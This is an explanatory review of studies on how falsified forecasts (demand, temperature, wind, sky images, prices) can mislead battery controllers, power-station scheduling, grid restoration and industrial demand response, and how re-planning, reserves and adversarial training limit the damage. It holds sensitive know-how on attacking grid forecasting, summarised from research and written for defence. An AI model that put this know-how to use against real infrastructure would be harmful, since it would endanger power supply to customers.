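They falsified the forecast in three separate ways, to increase the cost, the size of the largest single action, or the total amount of charging and discharging. Each column of the table shows the average increase in the targeted quantity.

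| Data and bound δ | Cost | Largest action | Total action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 2 | 85% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| PJM, 7 | 1,000% | 20% | 4.3% |
| PJM, 20 | 8,500% | 53% | 12% |
| Synthetic, 0.3 | 7.4% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Synthetic, 1 | 82% | 15% | 4% |
| Synthetic, 3 | 740% | 47% | 13% |

The cost increases in the table closely follow the formula and grow a hundredfold when the bound grows tenfold. The increases in the actions are roughly proportional to the bound. The study's abstract gives 8,500% and 13% together as results on real electricity demand, but the 13% matches the synthetic data. The figure for PJM demand was 12%.

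The last column gives a scale for judging the bound of 20. An error of size 20 spread evenly over 120 hours changes each hour by 20/√120, or about 1.8 units. If that raises total action by 12%, the controller normally charges or discharges about 15 units an hour.

The forecast error that raises this plan's cost the most keeps the same sign throughout, starting at its largest and fading to almost nothing by the end of the fifth day. At bound 20 it begins at 2.6 units, so the forecast for the first day is wrong by about a sixth. Li and colleagues describe their changes as minuscule to the human eye. That is hard to accept at this size, because anyone who compared the first day's forecast with actual demand would see a persistent gap. The description is fair at bound 2, where the error never reaches 2% of a normal hour's demand but still nearly doubles the cost.

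Random errors of the same size did much less harm in the tests. According to the formula, a random error adds about 60δ² on average to a plan of this length, and the worst error of that size adds almost a hundred times as much.

### Aiming at limits and wear

Real controllers have limits on power and charge, so there is usually no simple formula for the best plan, and the optimiser has to search for it numerically. Li and colleagues handle this case with a gradient, which measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly.

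The method first calculates how much each planned action would change if the forecast for each hour changed slightly. It then calculates how much each action contributes to the quantity that the person falsifying the data wants to influence, such as the highest charging rate. Multiplying the two gives each forecast hour's influence on that quantity, and the method changes the forecast in proportion to that influence, up to the bound.

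This approximation works best for small errors, and it fails completely when the target is the cost. With a correct forecast, the controller is already at the minimum cost, where the gradient is zero and so doesn't indicate which direction to move. Targeting the cost requires the curvature, and therefore Ψ.

The method falsified only a few hours of the forecast around the existing maximum when it aimed to raise the largest action, but shifted nearly every hour when it aimed to raise total action. At bound 20 on the PJM data, every case reached the maximum action that the controller allowed, so the battery stayed within its constraint but had nothing in reserve.

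Higher total action wears the battery more, and Li and colleagues point out that this could shorten its life. Some controllers limit how much the battery may charge and discharge. The controller in *Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems* (2026) checks every decision against such a limit, called a cycle budget. A false forecast could make such a controller waste its budget early, but couldn't make it exceed the budget.

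An attack can push the battery toward a limit while adding little to the cost, because the limit and the cost depend on different features of the forecast error. A false peak lasting a few hours leaves the charge off by a fixed amount, whereas a long error of one sign makes the charge drift further every hour. Under the formula without limits, an error that raises the largest action halfway through the 120 hours adds only about a twenty-sixth as much cost as the worst error of the same size.

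The separation is less clear for total action. Li and colleagues report that attacks on either kind of action raised costs less than the attack on cost did. But an error spread evenly over all 120 hours is close to the costliest pattern, and the same formula gives it about four-fifths of the maximum increase in cost. The formula ignores the limits in their tests, which may explain some of the difference.

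*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) gives better evidence for the general point. It simulates a house with an electric car. As the forecast got worse, the time that an MPC controller left the house outside its comfort limits rose from 103 to 1,443 hours a year. The cost changed by at most 10 New Zealand dollars, so an owner who watched only the bill would not have noticed the problem. Learned controllers with a guard that acts on the measured temperature were almost unaffected by the worse forecasts.

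### When no plan exists

A wrong forecast can also leave the optimiser without any plan that meets its limits. Suppose a battery holds 4 units above its minimum, can charge by at most 1 unit an hour, and must serve demand for three hours. True demand is 2 units an hour, so charging at full power leaves the battery 4 + 3 − 6 = 1 unit above its minimum. If the forecast is 3 units an hour, the result is 4 + 3 − 9 = −2, or 2 units below the minimum. No schedule can keep the battery within its limits under that forecast, so the optimiser returns the problem as infeasible, although the battery could have met the true demand.

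The inverter's next action depends on whether the programmer provided a fallback. Li and colleagues list infeasibility among the possible effects, but they measure only cost and actions in their experiments.

Designers often avoid the problem by turning a hard limit into a penalty. *Energy system device sizing under closed-loop operation with imperfect forecasts* (Koepele, Wallington and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated system with a battery, a heat pump and a heat store. The controller can plan to provide too little heat, with a high penalty in its calculation, so a plan always exists. But a bad forecast can then produce a valid plan that leaves a house cold.

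A forecast that is too low causes the opposite problem, a plan that looks workable but fails when carried out. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) studies grid operators who reconnect customers in stages after a blackout. If someone has altered the load forecast, the operators may reconnect more demand than the lines can supply, causing the restoration to fail.

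### What changes when the controller looks again

Li and colleagues describe a controller that observes the battery's charge every hour, but in their equations it chooses all its actions based on the starting charge. It therefore carries out the whole plan without correcting it, however far the charge drifts from the plan.

The reported percentages match the equations but not the description. For a 120-hour plan, the largest eigenvalue is about 5,884. Charging about 15 units every hour gives a normal cost of roughly 27,700. An error of size 20 adds 5,884 × 400, or about 2.35 million, which is 85 times the normal cost. The same calculation gives the reported 85% at a bound of 2 and a little over 1,000% at a bound of 7.

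By the end of those five days, the battery is almost 200 units from half-full, equal to about thirteen hours of the utility's entire demand. A real battery would have been full or empty long before then, but the formula has no such limit and keeps squaring the distance.

Even one more measurement of the battery's charge helps. In the two-hour example with errors of +1 and +1, the controller charges 0.8 units in the first hour. A measurement then shows a surplus of 0.8 units instead of the predicted shortage of 0.2. The controller still uses the forecast for the second hour, but it charges only 0.1 units instead of 0.6, which reduces the total cost from 3.6 to 2.1.

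The difference grows much larger over a longer period. If the forecast is one unit too high every hour, the unrevised plan adds about one unit of unwanted charge each hour and ends up almost 120 units off. With a controller that re-plans every hour, the charge settles about 1.6 units too high, because at that level the correction for the measured surplus cancels the extra charging caused by the false forecast.

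*On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2021) gives the formula for this case. The extra cost is a weighted sum of squared hourly action errors. Each error is the difference between what the controller did and what it should have done given the charge it had actually reached. The measured charge already reflects past mistakes, so the controller doesn't repeat them.

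The action depends on the current charge and a weighted sum of the forecasts (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*). For this battery, each hour's forecast counts 0.382 times as much as the forecast for the hour before. If an error in the forecast for the coming hour has a weight of 1, the same error in the forecasts for the next three hours has weights of 0.38, 0.15 and 0.06. A false forecast for tomorrow evening therefore has almost no effect on what the inverter does this morning.

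Applied to the same 120 hours, the two methods compare as follows:

| Direction of the error | Extra cost if the plan is never revised | Extra cost if the controller re-plans every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Costliest | 5,884δ² | 2.6δ² |
| Random, on average | 60δ² | 1.2δ² |
| Mildest | 0.05δ² | 0.5δ² |

At bound 20, the worst error therefore adds about 4% when the controller re-plans, compared with 8,500% when it doesn't. The direction of the error still matters, but the worst error is now only about five times as bad as the mildest and about twice as bad as a random one.

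Surprisingly, the bottom row of the table shows that re-planning raises the cost of the mildest errors. In the two-hour example with errors of +1 and −1, the controller charges 0.4 units by mistake, then measures the surplus and discharges to remove it. It discharges even more because the forecast for the second hour is too low. Re-planning therefore raises the cost to 0.9, from 0.4 under the unrevised plan, which would have let the two errors cancel.

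The result depends mostly on how far ahead the controller's plan is fixed. The largest eigenvalue grows roughly with the square of the plan's length, so the headline figure partly reflects the choice of five days. For a one-day plan the eigenvalue is about 242, and an error of the same relative size, about 12% of normal demand, would add about 350%. Some batteries do have to commit to a schedule for a day, such as the one on the Indian day-ahead market that cannot change its schedule. Running a battery on a five-day plan without revising it would be unusual. The battery controller in *Risk-aware stochastic scheduling of multi-market energy storage systems* (2025), for example, re-optimises at fixed intervals.

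### How far re-planning protects

The figure of 2.6 applies when each hour's demand forecast is wrong by the same amount in every plan that uses it. Someone who controls the feed could instead send a new false forecast every hour. With an error of size 20 in each forecast, the extra cost over five days could reach about 200%. That would take an error of around 18 units for the coming hour, which is more than the demand itself and would be obvious within the hour. With errors of size 2, the increase stays near 2%.

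Re-planning also needs a correct measurement of the charge, which Li and colleagues and the calculation above both assume. If the measurement came from the same compromised source as the forecast, the controller would have nothing reliable to correct its plan with. The controller also needs an accurate model of its own equipment, because being wrong about what charging does is a more serious problem than having a wrong demand figure. *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (2022) extends this kind of guarantee to systems with constraints and nonlinear behaviour, with the caveat that a controller can't keep the system stable if its predictions of how the system responds to its actions are bad enough.

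Some losses also can't be reversed by the time the controller detects them. In *Baseline-improved Economic Model Predictive Control for Optimal Microgrid Dispatch* (2025), a battery serves a small local grid that pays demand charges, which depend on the highest power it draws from the main grid. If the controller has planned the battery's discharge tightly around the forecast and demand turns out higher, the missing power comes from the main grid and sets a new peak that re-planning an hour later can't undo. Rules that required the battery to keep some charge at the end of its plan seemed a needless expense when forecasts were perfect, but they reduced the total yearly cost when forecasts were imperfect because the spare charge covered unexpected demand.

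Storage limits cause a similar problem. Koepele and colleagues simulate a controller that measures how much energy is stored and re-plans at every step. The heat store absorbs errors in the heat forecast until it is full or empty, and any further error leaves the system with too much or too little heat. Errors use up this buffer fastest when they keep the same sign, so the direction that dominates Ψ remains a problem even with re-planning. When the simulated forecasts got worse, the best designs spent less on the battery and more on solar panels and a larger heat store. Koepele and colleagues generated the errors with a random model that they didn't fit to real forecasts, so the direction of that shift is more useful than its size.

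Larger stores don't always remove this exposure. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) finds that batteries that take six hours or more to cycle already do worse at the modest levels of uncertainty found in day-ahead markets. These batteries have to commit further ahead, where forecasts are less accurate. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a controller does better with a shorter look-ahead when forecast errors are large compared with the disturbances being forecast.

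### Knowing the weak direction

The original tests also have more ordinary limitations. They are run entirely in simulation and use one battery with one state, while real systems have several energy stores that share lines and limits. The simulated battery also has to balance the demand of a whole utility.

They are also white-box tests, meaning the person falsifying the data knows A, B, C, Q and R exactly. Keeping these secret would give this battery only limited protection, because the most damaging error for the unrevised plan is a forecast that is too high or too low for days, which anyone could guess without seeing the code. An evenly spread error has about four-fifths of the worst error's effect. Secrecy would better protect a system with many interacting parts, where the most damaging error is harder to guess. However, the restoration study also considers black-box attackers, who can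 query the forecasting model without knowing its algorithm or parameters.

*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) tests, in simulation, a way to improve forecasts by correcting a forecaster's errors according to how much they affect the controller's plan. This correction cut expected cost by 2.6%. A generic correction with the same number of adjustable terms, which did not use the controller's sensitivity, cut it by 3.2% and did better in all 200 repetitions. Preciado regards the sensitivities as more useful for auditing a forecast than for repairing it, and limits the auditing to plans that the controller commits to and does not revise.

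## Temperature data, load forecasts and the scheduling of power stations

A battery can switch between charging and discharging almost at once, so a controller that re-plans every hour recovers from most forecast errors. Many power stations, however, need hours to start, so grid operators decide a day ahead which ones will run, based on a forecast of electricity demand, or load. That forecast depends heavily on temperature data, which usually comes from an outside weather service.

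Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, changed the temperatures used in load forecasts by at most 4°F (about 2.2°C) and simulated the effect on the scheduling of power stations. In their simulation of Switzerland, customers lost power on up to 22 days out of 70. The simulated operator had far fewer ways to recover than a real one, so the number of days is a poor guide to what would happen in Switzerland, but altered temperature data can still distort load forecasts and, through them, the scheduling of power stations.

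### From a temperature to a running power station

The data passes through four steps:

1. A weather service forecasts the next day's temperatures.
2. A neural network combines them with recent demand, the hour, the weekday and the season to forecast the load in each hour.
3. An optimiser chooses the cheapest set of generators that can meet this load. Engineers call this unit commitment.
4. The next day, the operator divides the real load among the generators that are running, which is called dispatch.

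In unit commitment, the optimiser decides for each generator *g* and hour *t* whether it is on (*u* = 1) or off (*u* = 0) and how much power *p* it produces. It minimises fuel and start-up costs under these main conditions:

- the sum of all *p* in hour *t* equals the forecast load L̂(*t*)
- each *p* lies between *u* times the generator's minimum output and *u* times its maximum
- *p* changes from one hour to the next by no more than the generator's ramp limit, the fastest rate at which it can raise or lower its output

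Dispatch replaces the forecast L̂(*t*) with the real load L(*t*), but the choices of *u* are already fixed by then. An error in the forecast can therefore leave the operator with generators that cannot meet real demand.

Operators guard against this with spinning reserve, which is spare capacity on generators that are already running. If that runs out and no other power is available, they resort to load shedding, disconnecting some customers to keep supply and demand in balance.

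### Two generators and an error of ten megawatts

Take two power stations, A and B, that can each produce 100 megawatts. A is cheaper, so B starts only if the forecast peak plus a 3% reserve exceeds 100 megawatts. The effect of a forecast error depends on its direction and on the real peak:

| Real peak | Forecast 10 MW too high | Forecast 10 MW too low |
|---|---|---|
| 95 MW | A and B run, though A would have been enough | A runs and is enough |
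| 105 MW | A and B run, and both are needed | Only A runs, and customers using 5 MW lose power |

Only two of the four errors do harm, and they do very different kinds of harm. Suppose starting B costs €3,000, and B must then run for six hours at its minimum output of 30 megawatts, at €20 more per megawatt-hour than A. The unnecessary start wastes €6,600. If customers value lost electricity at €10,000 per megawatt-hour, cutting 5 megawatts for an hour costs them €50,000, and some of them may depend on electric heating or medical equipment.

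A low forecast can also cause a shortage when there is capacity to spare. Suppose demand rises from 60 to 85 megawatts between five and six in the morning, and each station can raise its output by 15 megawatts an hour. If both are running at 30 megawatts at five, together they can reach 90 by six. But if a false forecast puts demand at six o'clock at 74 megawatts, A alone looks sufficient. Running alone, A starts at 60 megawatts and can reach only 75 by six, so customers are 10 megawatts short even though A has a capacity of 100 megawatts.

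High forecasts can also cause problems for the grid. With both stations running, output can't fall below 60 megawatts, so if demand drops to 50 megawatts at night, the operator has to export the surplus or switch something off. A surplus is usually much easier to handle than a shortage.

### The Swiss simulation

Chen, Tan and Zhang used hourly Swiss demand from 2015 to 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel to train and test three kinds of neural network. Demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts. Seven simulated generators with a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts had to meet this demand and keep a spinning reserve of 3% of the forecast load.

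The tests were black-box, meaning that the attacker falsifying the temperatures knew what type of network the operator used but not its parameters. In one approach, the attacker trains a substitute forecaster on historical data and relies on the real one making similar mistakes. In the other, the attacker queries the real forecaster to find which temperatures affect its output most. The table gives the average error of the load forecast as a percentage of the real load.

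| Type of network | Unaltered temperatures | Altered, using a substitute | Altered, using queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The network that was most accurate on unaltered data was not the hardest to mislead by both methods, and all three networks' forecasts got at least six times worse. Even changing the temperature data by no more than 1°F shifted the forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours.

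When the changes pushed the forecast up, the operator started generators it didn't need. An hour's operation normally cost about $72,000, and on some days the extra cost reached four to five times that. If that was the extra for the whole day, it added roughly a fifth to the day's operating cost.

Over ten weeks of data, when false temperatures pushed the load forecast down, the operator had to shed load on 19 days with the substitute method and 22 with the query method. The generators broke their ramp limits on 63 and 60 days respectively. Chen, Tan and Zhang don't report how often this happened under the unaltered forecast, so it is unclear on how many of those days the false temperatures were the cause.

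Switzerland's simulated generators could always have covered the peak with about 2,400 megawatts to spare, but customers lost power because some of them were off. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500-megawatt unit off, and real demand at midday then exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. A 3% reserve is at most about 290 megawatts, roughly twice the network's average error on unaltered data. That looks reasonable for ordinary errors, but it can't cover a deliberate error this large.

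### What the simulated operator could not do

The simulation fixes the list of running generators the day before and never revises it. If real demand is higher than forecast, the simulated operator can't start another unit, buy power from abroad or replace the false forecast, so it can only shed load. A real operator would notice within an hour or two that demand was 1,000 megawatts above the forecast. Switzerland also gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower, much of it from reservoirs whose turbines can start within minutes, and it trades heavily with its neighbours. Finland had no widespread blackout when demand jumped by about 1,000 megawatts in November 2023, although Fingrid had most of a day to prepare.

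The substitute method also had an unusual advantage: the substitute learned from exactly the same data as the operator's own network. Chen, Tan and Zhang acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could make this method less effective. The query method needs access to the forecaster but not to the data. They argue that companies selling forecasts as an online service might provide such access. A grid operator running its own model has no obvious reason to offer it.

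Another simplification works in the opposite direction. The Swiss model has no power lines, so it can't show overloads. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) included power lines, using a standard test network with 14 connection points and generating capacity of more than one and a half times the yearly peak. With unaltered forecasts, the operator never had to shed load. When someone who knew the network's layout altered the temperatures by up to 5°F, the operator shed load on more than 100 of 122 days. Altering the forecast at a single connection point was enough to cause this on more than 40 days. But this operator too could use only the generators chosen the day before, and its reserve was again 3%.

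### How operators correct the day-ahead plan

CAISO, the grid operator for most of California, corrects its plan in stages. After the day-ahead market closes, it can order more power stations to be ready, and a real-time market then deals with the remaining differences. The extra orders allow for uncertainty in net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. On the vast majority of days, CAISO sized them for the 75th percentile of that uncertainty or lower, according to *Comments on Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Configurable Parameters Working Group Presentation* (2026), from its Department of Market Monitoring. Orders sized for the 75th percentile would have covered about three out of four past forecast errors, and CAISO relied on the real-time market for the rest. It used the much stricter 97.5th percentile on only 4% of days in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on Market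 Issues and Performance* (2026).

In May 2026 CAISO began buying a new product, imbalance reserves, for the same purpose. It set the initial amount at the 90th percentile instead of the 97.5th. In a second set of comments, the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring supported this and suggested that an even smaller reserve would add little operational risk. In *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* (2026), the California Energy Storage Alliance did not oppose the launch but argued that the changes would undermine the reserve's main purpose. The alliance represents an industry that can sell these reserves, so it has an interest in larger ones. The monitors also pointed out that nothing in the real-time market makes a battery keep the charge it needs to deliver the reserve it has sold, which is a problem for both sides.

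California's practice shows that a fixed 3% reserve with no later correction is a harsh test, and that operators size reserves from past uncertainty. If a falsified forecast is off by more than those reserves can cover, the operator depends on whatever supply can start or arrive in time.

Neighbours may be unable to help if they have the same problem. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to much of the eastern United States. Most of the short-term and next-day load forecasts in the affected area were too low at the peak, according to MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott report highlights reliability impact*. The consultancy ScottMadden's *Winter Storm Elliott* reports an error of around 10% for Duke Energy Carolinas. That error was about as large as the one in the Swiss simulation, although nobody had falsified any data.

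PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, had forecast demand of about 127,000 megawatts for 23 December, but demand reached about 136,000, the American Public Power Association reports. PJM had been exporting power to Duke Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) but had to cut most exports at the peak. TVA had put a lot of extra generation on standby before the storm, but demand still exceeded its forecast.

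Operators in the south-east then shed more than 5,000 megawatts of demand, including 3,000 by TVA at the worst point, according to a presentation by US regulators' staff published by New York's reliability council (NYSRC, 2023). About 90,500 megawatts of generation was out of action at the same time, much of it because of the cold. Elliott is therefore some evidence that a forecast error is most dangerous in weather that also disables power stations and leaves neighbouring grids short of power, but only weak evidence that such an error alone causes blackouts.

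### Restarting a grid after a blackout

Operators have very little reserve when they restart a grid after a blackout. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* simulates a local network that splits into four islands, or microgrids, and reconnects customers in stages. The planner uses load forecasts that depend on weather data, and the test changed only a few entries in that data. The results varied enormously:

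| Microgrid | Altered entries needed to make a stage fail | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% |

A cruder method that altered 72 entries did about the same damage in microgrids 2 and 4 and none in microgrid 3. As with the battery, the choice of inputs to change mattered more than the total change.

The resulting errors in the load forecasts were tiny. In a run with eight altered entries, microgrid 4 withstood an error of 21 kilowatts in the first stage. The second stage failed when the real load was 2,844 kilowatts instead of the forecast 2,822, an error of 22 kilowatts, or 0.8%.

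The ramp limit caused the difference. Each microgrid relies on a grid-forming inverter, which sets the voltage and frequency for the others and has to absorb any imbalance. In the first stage, only its maximum output restricted it, but from the second stage on, the ramp limit also restricted how much it could change its output. All the other inverters stayed at their planned output. The study suggests having those inverters supply more power early on, so that the grid-forming one keeps some room to adjust. Operators on site could presumably also change the planned outputs once they saw the imbalance, but the test doesn't allow this.

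### Wind and solar forecasts

For wind and solar power, the dangerous error is a forecast that is too high. It has the same effect on unit commitment as a load forecast that is too low, because the operator leaves other generators switched off.

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) changed forecast wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second in white-box tests of two neural networks. One network predicted the output of single wind farms and the other predicted output for all of Germany. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) as a percentage of installed capacity. The last column shows the effect of adversarial training, in which developers train the network on inputs altered to mislead it.

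| Forecast | Unaltered | Random change | Designed change | Designed change after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farms | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% | 14.99% |
| All Germany | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% | 7.77% |

Germany had 63.9 gigawatts of wind capacity in 2021, so an error of 46% would have been about 29 gigawatts. By the power curve of a common turbine, a change of 0.5 metres per second in wind speed should never alter output by more than 10% of the turbine's maximum, so most of the error must come from the network rather than the physics of wind. The Swiss study doesn't separate the two, so part of its 9 to 13% may reflect how strongly demand depends on temperature.

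The input to the national model is a map of 8,500 wind speeds for each of five hours, whereas a wind farm's model uses a single series. Small changes to tens of thousands of numbers can add up, which probably explains much of the difference. However, the two models also differ in design, so the test doesn't confirm this. Adversarial training removed most of the national model's weakness but raised its error on unaltered data from 5.24% to 6.22%, so an operator using it would get slightly worse forecasts every day.

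*FEMUS-Nowcast* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports no such trade-off for very short-term solar forecasts made from photographs of the sky. The largest changes to the images multiplied the networks' typical error by 5 to 16, and adversarial training made the paper's new model much more resistant without reducing its accuracy. However, the tests may not have found the worst case. The most damaging method in the main comparison calculated its changes in a single step, although a method that refines them over many steps should normally do at least as much harm.

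Adversarial training also doesn't always help much. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tested it on a newer type of forecaster. On road traffic data, an attack raised the average error from 0.012 to 0.069, and adversarial training reduced it only to 0.065. None of the datasets in that comparison came from energy systems.

Ordinary weather errors can also reverse the ranking of forecasting models. Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, simulated solar plants at 100 US sites and added weather errors with the same statistical pattern as a real weather model's. With perfect weather data, a decision-tree method was the most accurate, with a typical error below 3% of average output in four of the five climate zones. Its error rose to about 27% when the typical error in forecast sunlight reached 30% of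 the clear-sky value. Neural networks that process the weather as a sequence were less accurate with perfect data, but their errors grew more slowly, and they were more accurate than the decision-tree method at medium to high levels of weather error.

The reason seems to be that these networks can rely on other information. In 250 test cases, large weather errors cut the influence of forecast weather on the prediction by a median of 39 percentage points, while recent output and fixed facts such as the sun's position gained influence. This protection weakened when the weather errors persisted from hour to hour, though persistence hardly affected the trees. Real weather errors tend to persist, so an operator who tests a forecaster with independent random errors will overrate it.

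### Errors that start inside the weather forecast

All these tests alter the weather data after the weather service has produced it, so an operator with a second supplier might notice a discrepancy. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) instead tests changes to the measurements that go into AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GenCast. It shows that carefully chosen changes can alter a forecast of extreme weather while leaving the overall statistics of the measurements almost the same.

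Such changes are harder to make convincingly than a limit of 4°F suggests. *FABLE* (2025), another study of attacks on weather models, requires altered data to preserve the normal relationships between neighbouring places and between successive hours. The Swiss simulation limits only the size of each change, so it could in principle raise the temperature reported for Zurich and lower Basel's in the same hour.

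If a false measurement did get through, the weather service would send the resulting forecast to all its customers. Neighbouring grid operators could then underestimate demand on the same day, as they did during Elliott, and each would count on imports that the others couldn't spare.

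## Electricity price forecasts and factories that shift their production

Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine also go into electricity price forecasts, and some factories plan their production around those prices. An aluminium smelter or a hydrogen plant uses so much power that moving part of its consumption to cheaper hours can save hundreds of thousands of euros a month. Engineers call this demand response. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Clemens Kortmann and Eike Cramer altered the data behind the price forecasts of four kinds of simulated plant and calculated the effect on their electricity bills. Changes they judged hard to notice cost the plants less than a tenth of their savings.

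That result is much milder than those for the battery on a five-day plan or the Swiss power stations. Much of the difference comes from how prices enter a production schedule.

### Buying power before the price exists

In Germany, one auction at noon sets the price for every quarter-hour of the following day. Until the end of September 2025 it set hourly prices, as Hirth (2026) explains in *Have wind and solar energy increased electricity price volatility?* Plant operators who buy in this auction must decide before noon how much power they want in each period, so they have to plan from a price forecast.

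Kortmann and Cramer trained a small neural network on German prices from 2023 and 2024, keeping November 2024 aside for testing. The network predicted all 24 hourly prices at once from the previous day's prices and the day-ahead forecasts of demand, onshore wind, offshore wind and solar output.

An optimiser then chose the plant's power use in each hour to minimise the forecast bill. It had to respect these constraints:

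- power stays between a minimum and a maximum
- power changes by no more than a set amount from one hour to the next
- the product store never overflows or runs empty, and ends the day half-full, as it began
- the day's output equals that of a plant running steadily

For the simplest version of the plant, the scheduling problem is a linear programme, an optimisation in which the cost and all the limits are weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. The plant follows the resulting schedule and pays the actual prices.

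### Two hours and two megawatt-hours

A hypothetical plant must use 2 megawatt-hours over two hours, with between 0.5 and 1.5 in each. The true price is €40 per megawatt-hour in the first hour and €80 in the second.

| Forecast prices | Average error | Planned use (MWh) | Actual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40, €80 (correct) | €0 | 1.5, then 0.5 | €100 |
| €140, €180 | €100 | 1.5, then 0.5 | €100 |
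| €65, €55 | €25 | 0.5, then 1.5 | €140 |
| None (steady running) | – | 1, then 1 | €120 |

Adding €100 to both forecasts doesn't change which plan is cheapest, because every plan uses 2 megawatt-hours and its expected bill therefore rises by €200. The forecast of €65 and €55 has an average error a quarter as large, but it ranks the hours in the wrong order, so the plant pays €20 more than if it had ignored prices.

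Almost any forecast error moved the plan a little for the battery described by the matrix Ψ, but a linear programme can ignore one error and respond sharply to a slightly larger one. Errors of +19 and −19 give forecasts of €59 and €61 and leave the schedule unchanged. Errors of +21 and −21 give €61 and €59, which reverses the order of the prices and moves a whole megawatt-hour. Kortmann and Cramer explain that the constraints enclose a many-sided shape with the cheapest plan at one of its corners, so a forecast error affects the schedule only if it makes another corner look cheaper.

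Small forecast errors can trigger these sudden switches, but they can cause only small losses. If the true prices were €60 and €62, errors of just over €1 in each hour could reverse the plan, and the plant would lose €2. The €40 loss in the table requires errors large enough to close a €40 gap.

A general bound follows from the same reasoning. At the forecast prices, the chosen plan costs no more than the truly best one. Any extra cost at the true prices must therefore come from forecast errors in hours where the two plans differ:

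extra cost ≤ sum over all hours of |forecast error| × |difference in energy use|

Mukherjee and Panda prove this for a battery, and the same argument applies to the plant. With forecasts of €65 and €55, the bound is 25 × 1 + 25 × 1 = €50, and the actual loss is €40. With €100 added to both prices, the plans are the same, so the bound is zero.

In this two-hour case only the order of the prices matters, as Falezza argued for batteries. Over a full day, the size of the price differences can also matter, because a plant whose product store is nearly full may have to give up one cheap hour to use another.

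Ordinary price forecasts for other markets show the same gap between accuracy and profit that Falezza found for batteries. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) compared methods of forecasting day-ahead prices and found no apparent correlation between gains in accuracy and gains in profit per trade on data from the European exchange EPEX. The correlation was clearer on the Iberian and New England markets.

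### The largest error and the mirrored profile

Kortmann and Cramer altered the network's inputs in two ways. The first pushed the price forecast as far as possible from the original, which tended to move the whole day's forecast prices up or down together.

The second aimed to reverse the day's pattern of high and low prices. It pushed the forecast towards a target that put each hour's price on the opposite side of the day's average, three times as far away. For the two-hour plant, whose average price is €60, the targets would be €120 and €0. The forecast of €65 and €55 might result if the altered inputs could move the network's forecast only part of the way to those targets.

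The attack rate, Kortmann and Cramer's term for the perturbation bound, limits how much each input value can change. A rate of 1.0 corresponds to roughly one standard deviation, the typical spread of that input, and 0.1 to about a tenth of that. They also removed physically impossible changes, such as solar power at night.

By the usual measures, the first method changed the price forecast two to three times as much as the mirrored profile did, but it did far less harm to the schedule. Under the first method, the four plants kept almost all their savings at a rate of 0.1 and more than 60% at 0.5.

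Kortmann and Cramer attribute this partly to the fact that multiplying every price by the same factor doesn't change a linear programme's best plan. Mukherjee and Panda found that shifting every price by the same amount, which is a different change, barely matters to a battery. It doesn't matter at all to a load that must buy a fixed amount of energy, such as a fleet of electric cars. Three of the four plants don't meet that condition exactly, because their efficiency varies with how hard they run, so a uniform price error can still have a small effect on them.

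### Four electrolysis plants

The four plants use electric current to refine copper, smelt aluminium, make chlorine, or split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The table gives the November 2024 results for the two largest. The extra costs are those of shifting production according to the mirrored forecast rather than an unaltered one.

| | Aluminium, 90 MW | Hydrogen, 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Bill with steady running | €7,412,000 | €8,235,000 |
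| Bill with shifted production | €7,107,000 | €7,339,000 |
| Saving | €305,000 | €896,000 |
| Extra cost at rate 0.05 | €3,500 | €10,100 |
| Extra cost at rate 0.1 | €16,800 | €40,900 |
| Extra cost at rate 0.5 | €401,500 | €785,500 |

At a rate of 0.1, the aluminium plant kept about 94% of its saving, the hydrogen plant 95%, the chlorine plant 93% and the copper plant 96%. For the smelter, €16,800 is roughly 0.2% of the month's bill, so an accountant could easily mistake it for ordinary forecasting error.

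The cost rises faster than the size of the alteration. Raising the rate fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, multiplied the aluminium plant's extra cost by 24. This fits how a linear programme responds, because a larger error reverses the price order of more pairs of hours, including pairs with wider price gaps.

Above a rate of 0.375, shifting production cost the aluminium plant more than running steadily would have. At 0.5, the plant was €96,500 worse off. The hydrogen plant's extra cost was almost twice as large, but it still came out €110,500 ahead because its original savings were larger. The chlorine plant kept about 11% of its savings and the copper plant about 25%.

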